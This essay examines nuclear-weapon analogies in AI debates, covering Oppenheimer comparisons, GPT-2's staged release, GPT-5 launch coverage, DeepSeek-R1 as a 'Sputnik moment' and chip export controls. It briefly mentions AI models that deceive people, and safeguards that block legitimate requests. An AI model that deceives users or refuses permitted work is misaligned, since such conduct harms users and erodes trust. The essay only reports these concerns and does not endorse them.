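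Altman cited Oppenheimer to explain why he thought new technology was inevitable. In a New York Times profile in March 2023, he mentioned that they share a birthday and paraphrased him as believing that "technology happens because it is possible". Oppenheimer was talking about "the deep things in science", which he said people find "because it was possible to find them". That is more plausible for science than for technology. Anyone with uranium and a neutron source could have discovered fission, but the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford existed because the US government decided to pay for them. German scientists knew the same physics, but Germany never built a bomb.

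Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* reached cinemas in July 2023 and made the comparison widely familiar. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opens with the film's meeting between Oppenheimer and Truman. Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, and Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* draws a different lesson, that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and should not do so again. Altman complained on Twitter that the film would not inspire children to become physicists.

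Amodei prefers the comparison with Szilard, saying he identifies with the physicist who conceived of the chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Krishnan reports that Amodei urges employees and interviewers to read Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. By the time Cory Weinberg visited Rhodes, now 89, for The Information in 2026, Anthropic's employee book club had ordered 100 copies and invited him to speak. Rhodes sees things differently from Amodei. He was struck by the "moral panic" about AI, which he said accompanies every new technology. Preachers in 17th-century England, for example, called coal the "devil's excrement". Rhodes said societies slowly surround a technology with legal, moral and cultural controls.

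Rhodes is right about the pattern, but it is reassuring only if the controls arrive in time. Britain passed its first Clean Air Act in 1956, about three centuries after those sermons and four years after a London smog that killed thousands. The METR results on faster AI research are a reason to doubt that we will have nearly as long to control AI.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita went back to Rhodes's book with a narrower question. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, wanted to know why physicists who understood the danger kept working, and found reasons that he thinks AI developers now repeat:

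- They believed that discovery was unstoppable. Niels Bohr held that knowledge is the basis of civilisation, and Rhodes adds that the scientific method "doesn't filter for benevolence".
- They feared that the enemy would get there first. In their 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Peierls warned that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still recommended building one, because Germany might be doing so and only a counter-threat would protect against it.
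- States came to treat the bomb as a mark of national power, and those without it resented being told that only others needed it.
- Many could not believe that the worst would happen. Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but did not think it likely. Tallarita confesses to the same failing: he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing his life in any meaningful way.

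He concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. OpenAI's 2023 proposal contains the first of these arguments almost word for word. OpenAI thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

The second reason, fear of a rival, is the easiest to test against history. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised in 1941 that some country would build the bomb, and he took sleeping pills every night for at least the next 28 years. But by late 1944 Allied intelligence had established that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this. He was the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. The others found different reasons to continue, so removing the fear that had started the work did almost nothing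 to stop it. This suggests that a government may not slow AI much by reassuring each developer about the others, although AI companies do have real rivals, whose products they can try for themselves.

The comparison captures the builders' motives quite well, but their position less well. Oppenheimer worked for a general, Leslie Groves, in a wartime programme with one customer, and had nothing like a company head's power over release. Gibbons likens that power to the president's, although voters elect only the president. Gibbons also notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear first strike, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it.

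Commercial pressure is another difference. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies pay for the next model partly by selling the current one, so each month of delay costs them revenue. RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the industry, reports his conclusion that competition has overridden personal commitments about safety. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks in its subtitle why society gives "ruthless private companies" such power. One could answer that the United States used the atomic bomb within a month of testing it, even though the Manhattan Project had no shareholders.

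Amodei's reading of the story emphasises the scientists' loss of control. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other government advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered one anyway, and in 1954 the government stripped Oppenheimer of his clearance. David Rieff and Steve Wasserman discuss his loyalty to the state that did this in ScheerPost's *Oppenheimer, the Bomb and the Price of Serving the State* (2026). Today the people in that situation are mostly employees of AI companies, who can object or leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor his former employer OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Coxon could publish his reasons the same day, unlike Rotblat, who had to keep quiet about his.

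### Flattery, incumbents and distraction

Critics think this rhetoric mainly benefits the people who use it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that predictions of catastrophe cast AI's builders as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated power. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story the industry has imposed.

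This objection works better against the Oppenheimer comparison than against the statement. A chief executive who compares himself to Oppenheimer is also claiming that his product matters as much as the bomb, which flatters him and helps him with investors. But many of the statement's signatories had nothing to sell, and Meta did not join them, though it had as much to gain from the hype as anyone. A self-serving warning can also be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, distrust the motives of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

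A related charge is that frightened governments will write rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. OpenAI's proposal doesn't fit the simplest version of this charge, because it would have exempted companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" and applied to frontier developers, including OpenAI. But the company also judged the risks of existing systems, including those it was selling, to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and recommended no special treatment for them. The strict rules would have applied to products that did not exist yet, and a newcomer who later reached the threshold would have faced audits and licences that OpenAI never faced as it grew.

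The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. Within weeks of the statement, a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and argued for discussing "actual risks" instead. O'Sullivan gives the example of an algorithm dictating warehouse workers' movements.

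The Center had anticipated the complaint. In its press release, it called addressing the harms people already suffer crucial, and Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. The signatories' position was therefore consistent, but a person can sincerely care about two problems and still draw attention away from one of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and gives reasons to doubt several. For example, investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both.

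Experiments can test whether people who read about extinction come to care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later surveys they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how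 much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first survey. In the second survey, the extinction group rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that suggested the headlines distracted people from those harms. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third survey. In every group of the third survey, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

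That is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least just after they read a handful of headlines. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But a survey participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a ministry with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. O'Sullivan's better evidence concerns institutions. He points out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

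Extinction warnings may also affect the public less than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that the warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. On that evidence, the extinction statement's signatories have more reason to be disappointed in it than campaigners against present harms have to fear it.

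### From the statement to Bletchley

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September 2023. In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused, because ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas and Britain had set up its frontier AI taskforce before the statement appeared.

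The institutions have proved less durable than the IAEA. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that summer the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. No international authority can inspect frontier developers, and no treaty sets a threshold above which they must submit to audits.

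The signatories' companies kept building more powerful models, which the statement had not asked them to stop doing. Franzen reports that in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier and admit more outside observers. Similarly, OpenAI had suggested in May 2023 that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year.

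## GPT-2 and GPT-5: alarm before release and what followed

The signatories of 2023 were worried about systems that nobody had built yet, but OpenAI had earlier raised the alarm about a model it had already finished. Its *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, introduced the language model GPT-2 and explained why OpenAI would not release the full version.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

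GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, most famously with a story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI expected people to misuse this ability for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

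OpenAI's evidence of danger was a set of hand-picked samples. GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it also sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure withholding the full version was right and that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to gain time for discussion. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term comes from, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first so that the flaw can be fixed before the public hears about it, but there is no similar fix for readers' willingness to believe fluent prose.

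The announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei was one of its authors, and in 2026 his own company withheld a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

When OpenAI announced its tentative decision, it cited only "concerns about malicious applications". Journalists turned the decision into a slogan. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The Verge was still using "too dangerous" when it reported the model's release in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

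Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on fast.ai the day after the announcement, argued for release because that side had received little careful thought. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations that OpenAI wanted publicity. In late 2016 the same writer had searched the output of similar models for one plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about unicorns. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

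OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, about 8 percent as many as the full model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example and withheld their largest models. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 articles they saw. MIT Technology Review noted in August that people still disagreed over whether OpenAI had taken a smart precaution or staged a publicity stunt.

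OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so OpenAI thought releasing it would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's statement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public had used only the smaller versions of GPT-2 in the nine months before it was written. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, and it expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable. The record supports only the conclusion that the smaller versions did no harm anyone noticed.

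### GPT-5, July and August 2025

The alarm before GPT-5 came from an interview, and OpenAI never proposed to hold the model back. On 23 July 2025 the comedian Theo Von published a conversation with Sam Altman as episode *#599* (2025) of his podcast This Past Weekend. Von brought up Yoshua Bengio's warnings about models that deceive people, and asked how such things felt to the people building AI. Altman said that scientists sometimes look at their creation and ask what they have done: "Maybe it's great. Maybe it's bad". He gave the example of the Manhattan Project scientists watching the Trinity test, and said he thought that "people working on AI have that feeling in a very deep way".

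He was therefore comparing how two groups of builders felt, and he was talking about AI as a whole. He said nothing about how much damage GPT-5 could do. He then offered "a less dramatic example", the transistor, which engineers spent decades making smaller until it was in everything and nobody thought about it. "I do think that's what AI is going to be like," he said. The transistor is very unlike a bomb, so quoting only the first half of his answer largely misrepresents his forecast.

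Earlier in the conversation, Altman said that he had given GPT-5 an emailed question that morning that he didn't quite understand, and it had answered perfectly. He felt "useless relative to the AI", and then "got over it quickly". A single email is weak evidence, and people can badly misjudge AI tools. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools, while believing that the tools had made them faster.

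Several outlets combined these remarks. Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* quoted Altman in its headline as saying "The Manhattan Project feels very fast, like there are no adults in the room". He had said "very fast" when Von asked whether AI was moving too quickly. He made the remark about adults much later, while discussing where data centres might go, and meant that nobody knows how the future will turn out. Windows Central inferred that OpenAI might be about to ship "a product that could pose an existential threat to humanity". The American Bazaar likewise linked the Manhattan Project to Altman's testing of GPT-5. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, put "No one knows what happens next" in the headline, which Altman had said when Von asked whether a history student could still become a historian.

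On the evening of 6 August, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars, without explanation. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Teases OpenAI GPT-5 Release With Cryptic ‘Death Star’ Post* (2025) called the comparison "at best, a little odd". 9to5Mac's *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal* took it as a hint that something big was coming, which seems right. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told journalists the same day that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD level expert in any topic".

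OpenAI released GPT-5 to everyone, including free users, on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported large improvements in reliability. With web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, the previous default in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, its answers were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. In one test, researchers removed the images from questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

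How large GPT-5's advance looks depends on which earlier model it is compared with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. This was roughly 27 times the horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, but only about one and a half times that of o3, released four months before GPT-5. People who had kept up with OpenAI's releases had therefore already seen most of the advance since GPT-4.

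Many of them were disappointed. Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, described GPT-5 as an upgrade rather than a great leap, and quoted a researcher who called it a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". During the launch broadcast, OpenAI showed mislabelled charts, one of which made GPT-5 look less deceptive than it was. Altman called this a "mega chart screwup", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*, a reporter's account of a dinner with Altman the following week, described the model as roughly on par with Google's and Anthropic's models, whereas GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals.

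Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, about the same evening, found GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at coding and writing. Yet the launch had caused the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, mainly because the company had cut off GPT-4o overnight. Some users had become emotionally attached to the older model, and OpenAI soon restored it. Altman had told Von that he was afraid of what AI would do to users' mental health and had no answer. That fear got less attention than the Manhattan Project comparison, though it proved much more relevant to the launch.

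The launch also included one claim about actual weapons. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but it turned on the corresponding safeguards. Unlike the Trinity remark, this warning was about a specific harm and changed how OpenAI released the model.

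### News the size of a nuclear bomb

Chinese technology journalists use nuclear language more freely. The common expressions 核弹级 (*hédàn jí*, "nuclear-bomb-level") and 核爆 (*hébào*, "nuclear explosion") usually describe how big the news is. In July 2025, for example, a headline from the AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) used "nuclear-level" to describe a preview of GPT-5, not a danger posed by the model.

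Similar expressions are common in Chinese. A hit product is a 爆款, literally an "explosive item", and a triumphant launch is a 王炸, the unbeatable pair of jokers in a popular card game. English has older examples. "Blockbuster" referred to a large British bomb before it came to mean a successful film, and the bikini is named after the Pacific atoll where the United States tested an atomic bomb a few days before the swimsuit's debut in 1946.

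A longer example is *编程革命彻底爆发!刚刚,OpenAI最强智能体上线ChatGPT*, from Xinzhiyuan (新智元), which announces that the "programming revolution" has completely erupted. It covers the May 2025 launch of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The article describes the launch as "earth-shaking" and announces a new era, then explains prices and how the agent fixes bugs, but contains no warning. Competition for attention probably explains some of the dramatic language, since Xinzhiyuan had published more than 14,500 articles on the NetEase platform alone by February 2026.

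No one seems to have systematically counted nuclear or explosive headlines about AI in either language, so the examples below, most of them in English, show how the uses differ but not how common each is.

| Date | Outlet or author | Wording | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2019 | MIT Technology Review | "fake-news-spewing AI" | Danger |
| 7 November 2019 | The Verge | "too dangerous to share" | Danger, attributed to OpenAI |
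| May 2025 | 新智元 | 彻底爆发 ("completely erupts") | Emphasis |
| July 2025 | Xinzhiyuan | "nuclear-level" preview | Emphasis |
| 24 July 2025 | Lichtenberg | "fears for humanity" | Danger |
| Shortly before 7 August 2025 | Windows Central | "afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation" | Danger |
| 7 August 2025 | Asianet Newsable | "Cryptic 'Death Star' Post" | Emphasis |
| 7 August 2025 | 9to5Mac | "teased by a Death Star" | Emphasis |
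| 7 August 2025 | Krietzberg | "Slaughterhouse GPT-5" | A joke about the launch |
| April 2026 | Krishnan | "Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb" | Both |
| Mid-2026 | Sputnik, in Chinese | 数字核武器 ("digital nuclear weapons") | Danger |

Another case is Benzinga's August 2025 article *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*, whose headline adds that he is "not joking about the risks". The body of the article reports the transistor comparison, so it gives a fairer account than the headline.

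The vocabulary in the Chinese headlines helps distinguish warnings from celebration. Sputnik's headline about the CIA director's warning uses 核武器, the ordinary noun for a nuclear weapon, while the celebratory headlines use nuclear terms to rate an announcement or describe an eruption. A literal English translation can lose this difference. "Nuclear-level GPT-5" sounds like a security warning to someone who doesn't know the idiom, so a collection of translated headlines could easily make Chinese journalists seem more frightened of AI than they are.

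### Whether alarm sells

Many critics think the frightening claims are advertising too, because they make the product sound extraordinarily powerful. But critics can also help the company if they accept its description of the product and object only to the consequences. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel named this "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with Cory Doctorow's example of Facebook, in which someone who warns that its advertisements control people's minds is repeating what the company would like advertisers to believe.

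Windows Central's article fits this description well. It took a remark about scientists' feelings, added a threat to humanity that Altman had not mentioned, and attached both to a product about to launch. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later complaint by Vinsel that critical researchers keep choosing hyped technologies that hardly anyone uses yet over those already causing harm. By August 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so this complaint no longer applied to it.

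OpenAI was promoting GPT-5 that summer. About two weeks before the launch, it invited five developers, including Willison (2025), to its headquarters to try the model in front of a professional camera crew. Sales went well despite the reviews, and Altman told the reporters at dinner that revenue from developers' use of OpenAI's models had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. None of this shows that the Trinity remark brought in customers. The remark may even have hurt, because it raised expectations that the model failed to meet.

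Fear can also put customers off. Von told Altman that he didn't use ChatGPT much, partly because he worried about who would see his personal information. When Von asked how the public would vote on stopping AI, Altman guessed that most ChatGPT users would vote to keep it going and most other people would find it scary and vote to stop it. If he is right, people who fear AI are unlikely to subscribe. Alarm can also bring regulation, and safeguards added after a serious warning sometimes block legitimate requests.

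If OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 were marketing, they were more plausibly aimed at investors than at subscribers. OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in February 2019, but it created a for-profit arm the following month and announced a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft that July. The timing suggests the warnings may have been meant to attract investors, though Microsoft had better reasons to invest than concern that GPT-2 could produce spam.

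Giving something up is better evidence of a speaker's sincerity than using frightening words. OpenAI lost the goodwill of many researchers by withholding GPT-2, because they expected a laboratory with "open" in its name to publish its work. Altman gave up nothing by making the Trinity comparison, since OpenAI released GPT-5 to everyone fifteen days later. OpenAI was also holding back better models than GPT-5 that August, but only "because we don't have the capacity", Altman said in Fortune (2025).

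### False alarms and stronger models

Whatever the motive for a warning, a model turning out to be harmless does not by itself show that the warning was unjustified. Suppose a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as a delay. If delay would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. At a chance of one in a hundred, 99 out of 100 delays would turn out to have been unnecessary, and the policy would still be right. Bad warnings can be defended the same way no matter how many prove false, so the evidence offered at the time has to justify the estimated probability. The GPT-2 samples OpenAI published in 2019 justified concern about spam and propaganda, but came nowhere near justifying a comparison to nuclear weapons.

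A warning about a type of technology can also be early. The misuses that OpenAI listed in 2019 became routine with better models, and since 2024 the company has published regular reports on accounts it banned for using ChatGPT in scams and influence operations. METR later estimated GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds. GPT-5's is roughly 4,100 times as long, which happens to be close to Grace's factor of 4,500 for the atomic bomb. The units aren't comparable, and AI took six and a half years and many releases to make that gain. Still, experience with GPT-2 provides very little evidence about the safety of a model that much more capable.

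AI also kept advancing after GPT-5's disappointing launch. METR's progress report that summer said AI's autonomous capabilities might recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which is seven times GPT-5's. Anyone who decided in August 2025 that talk of dangerous models was only hype had reason to reconsider within nine months.

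But people sometimes learn the wrong lesson from false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings were false. The warnings there are no less accurate when a tornado does come, but fewer people seem to act on them. AI companies face a harder version of this problem because, unlike weather forecasters, they sell the thing they warn about.

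A warning that proves unnecessary damages trust less if it was specific. OpenAI named the misuses it feared from GPT-2, released the model in steps and reported what it found, so others could see where it had been too cautious. OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5 refer to a stated threshold, so later tests can check whether the model reaches it. Altman's Trinity comparison contained no prediction that GPT-5 could confirm or refute, but it probably made people less likely to pay attention to a testable warning.

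Outside evaluators could make warnings more credible if they can measure reliably and publish freely. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, done under a non-disclosure agreement, did not fully meet either condition (METR, 2026). The time-horizon result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the model's runs, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could post it.

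## DeepSeek-R1 and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

On 20 January 2025, six months before Altman talked about the Trinity test, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The release caused one of the biggest scares over a single AI model, though DeepSeek had given no warning about it. People were alarmed that a Chinese company had built R1, apparently for very little money, and hardly anyone was afraid of what the model might do.

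Developers commonly teach models to reason by training them on solutions written by people. DeepSeek first tried using only reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It gave its base model, DeepSeek-V3, problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises, and rewarded correct answers in a fixed layout. Accuracy on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from under 16 percent to more than 70, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then started again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, training on selected answers, and more reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 79.8 percent on the competition, compared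 with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model.

R1 became famous for costing $5.6 million. *Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Causes Record $588B Nvidia Loss* (2025) contrasted that figure with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies spend. But the figure covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which used 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. R1's own training cost another $294,000, by DeepSeek's later account. The run was cheap, but comparing its cost with a rival's whole budget is like comparing the cost of assembling one bomb with the cost of the Manhattan Project.

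By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors were selling technology shares around the world. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI companies use, lost $592.7 billion in market value, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* calls this 17 percent fall the worst one-day loss in Wall Street history. The shares rose almost 9 percent the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

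### Sputnik and the lost lead

The day before the crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025). The Soviet Union put Sputnik, an 84-kilogram metal ball with a radio transmitter, into orbit on 4 October 1957. The launch surprised the United States and started the space race, as The Daily Beast explained. The rocket frightened Americans because it could also carry a warhead across an ocean, and so did the discovery that they were second in a field where they had assumed they were first.

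A Sputnik comparison is therefore about which country is ahead. The bombing of Hiroshima led Oppenheimer and others to propose international control of nuclear technology. The United States responded to Sputnik, which harmed nobody, by trying to catch up with the Soviet Union. Within a year it had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had approved money for science teaching. Some of the fear of falling behind was misplaced. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States had more missiles.

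R1 doesn't fit the Sputnik comparison very well, because the Soviet Union was the first to reach orbit, while OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, before R1 came out. The first Soviet atomic bomb might be a closer match. It copied stolen American plans and ended a four-year American monopoly. R1 ended OpenAI's lead in reasoning models after about four months, and OpenAI said afterward that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

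### From an essay to the Genesis Mission

People were already discussing an AI Manhattan Project when R1 appeared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for one in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which was as much a forecast as a proposal. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers to a secure site. He thought leaving the job to a startup was as absurd as developing the atomic bomb by "letting Uber just improvise".

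The AI "Manhattan Project" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in November 2024 was more modest than its name suggests. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for top priority in defence supplies. Under this programme the companies would keep their models, and the government would become a very large customer. Three months later, Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, where the original project had enriched its uranium. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

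In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission aims to speed up research by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with companies' AI models. Its stated goals do not include building superintelligence. The order provided no new money. In December the Energy Department announced about $320 million for the mission, a little over 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. China-US Focus notes that the same administration had significantly cut federal research funding.

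Private companies were spending as much as the Manhattan Project had cost, or far more. Meta alone planned to invest up to $65 billion in 2025, more than twice the wartime project's cost, and the backers of Stargate, a data-centre venture that Trump had announced at the White House, hoped to raise $500 billion. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) had already pointed out that in AI, unlike in the Manhattan Project, the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post said more harshly that Genesis shows the American state declining from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". DuPont and other contractors also did much of the work in the 1940s, but the government owned the plants and everything they made.

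Gibbons mainly objects to the comparison's effect on policy. In her September 2026 article, she names the Manhattan Project framing as one of three parts of the nuclear analogy that analysts have neglected, and she says in its title that such analogies are steering AI policy "off course". She wants to give the US government "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project is a poor model for that because its managers measured success by how soon they had a working bomb, a measure that would count a month-long safety test as a month lost.

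The dangers Gibbons lists also come mostly from people misusing models after release, for example to make biological weapons, attack infrastructure or manipulate markets. Being first to build a more capable model doesn't reduce any of these dangers, and may bring them about sooner. Someone who expects a hostile government to get superintelligence first could reply that they are all minor compared with permanent defeat. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a lead would be decisive and whether it would last.

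Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the original Manhattan Project's security at Los Alamos. He concludes that an AI project guarded just as well would still have rivals close behind it, leaving little time for safety research at the end. His work is one of 43 drawing lessons from nuclear history that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries instead that such analogies comfort people. People who are uncertain reach for a story from history, and the story usually has a reassuring end. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in three years, and its sponsors won the war. A government that adopts the name may assume that its own project will end just as well.

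### Chips as uranium

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent of uranium or plutonium, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends treating them like enriched uranium, by tracking where they are and stopping smugglers. Hatz describes a related plan by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Countries that joined O'Keefe's plan would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

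The comparison between chips and uranium works well for production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines it needs to print the finest circuits. The comparison works less well for use. A bomb requires a critical mass of uranium, but a developer with 90 percent of the chips for a model can still train one that is slightly worse or slightly late. A company can also rent chips in another country over the internet. However, chips go out of date within a few years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. Controls on chips can therefore make a rival's existing stockpile less useful over time, which controls on uranium cannot do.

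The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and that Washington banned a year later. Supporters of controls concluded that the first rules were too loose, while others noted that shortages had pushed Chinese developers to make models that need less computing power.

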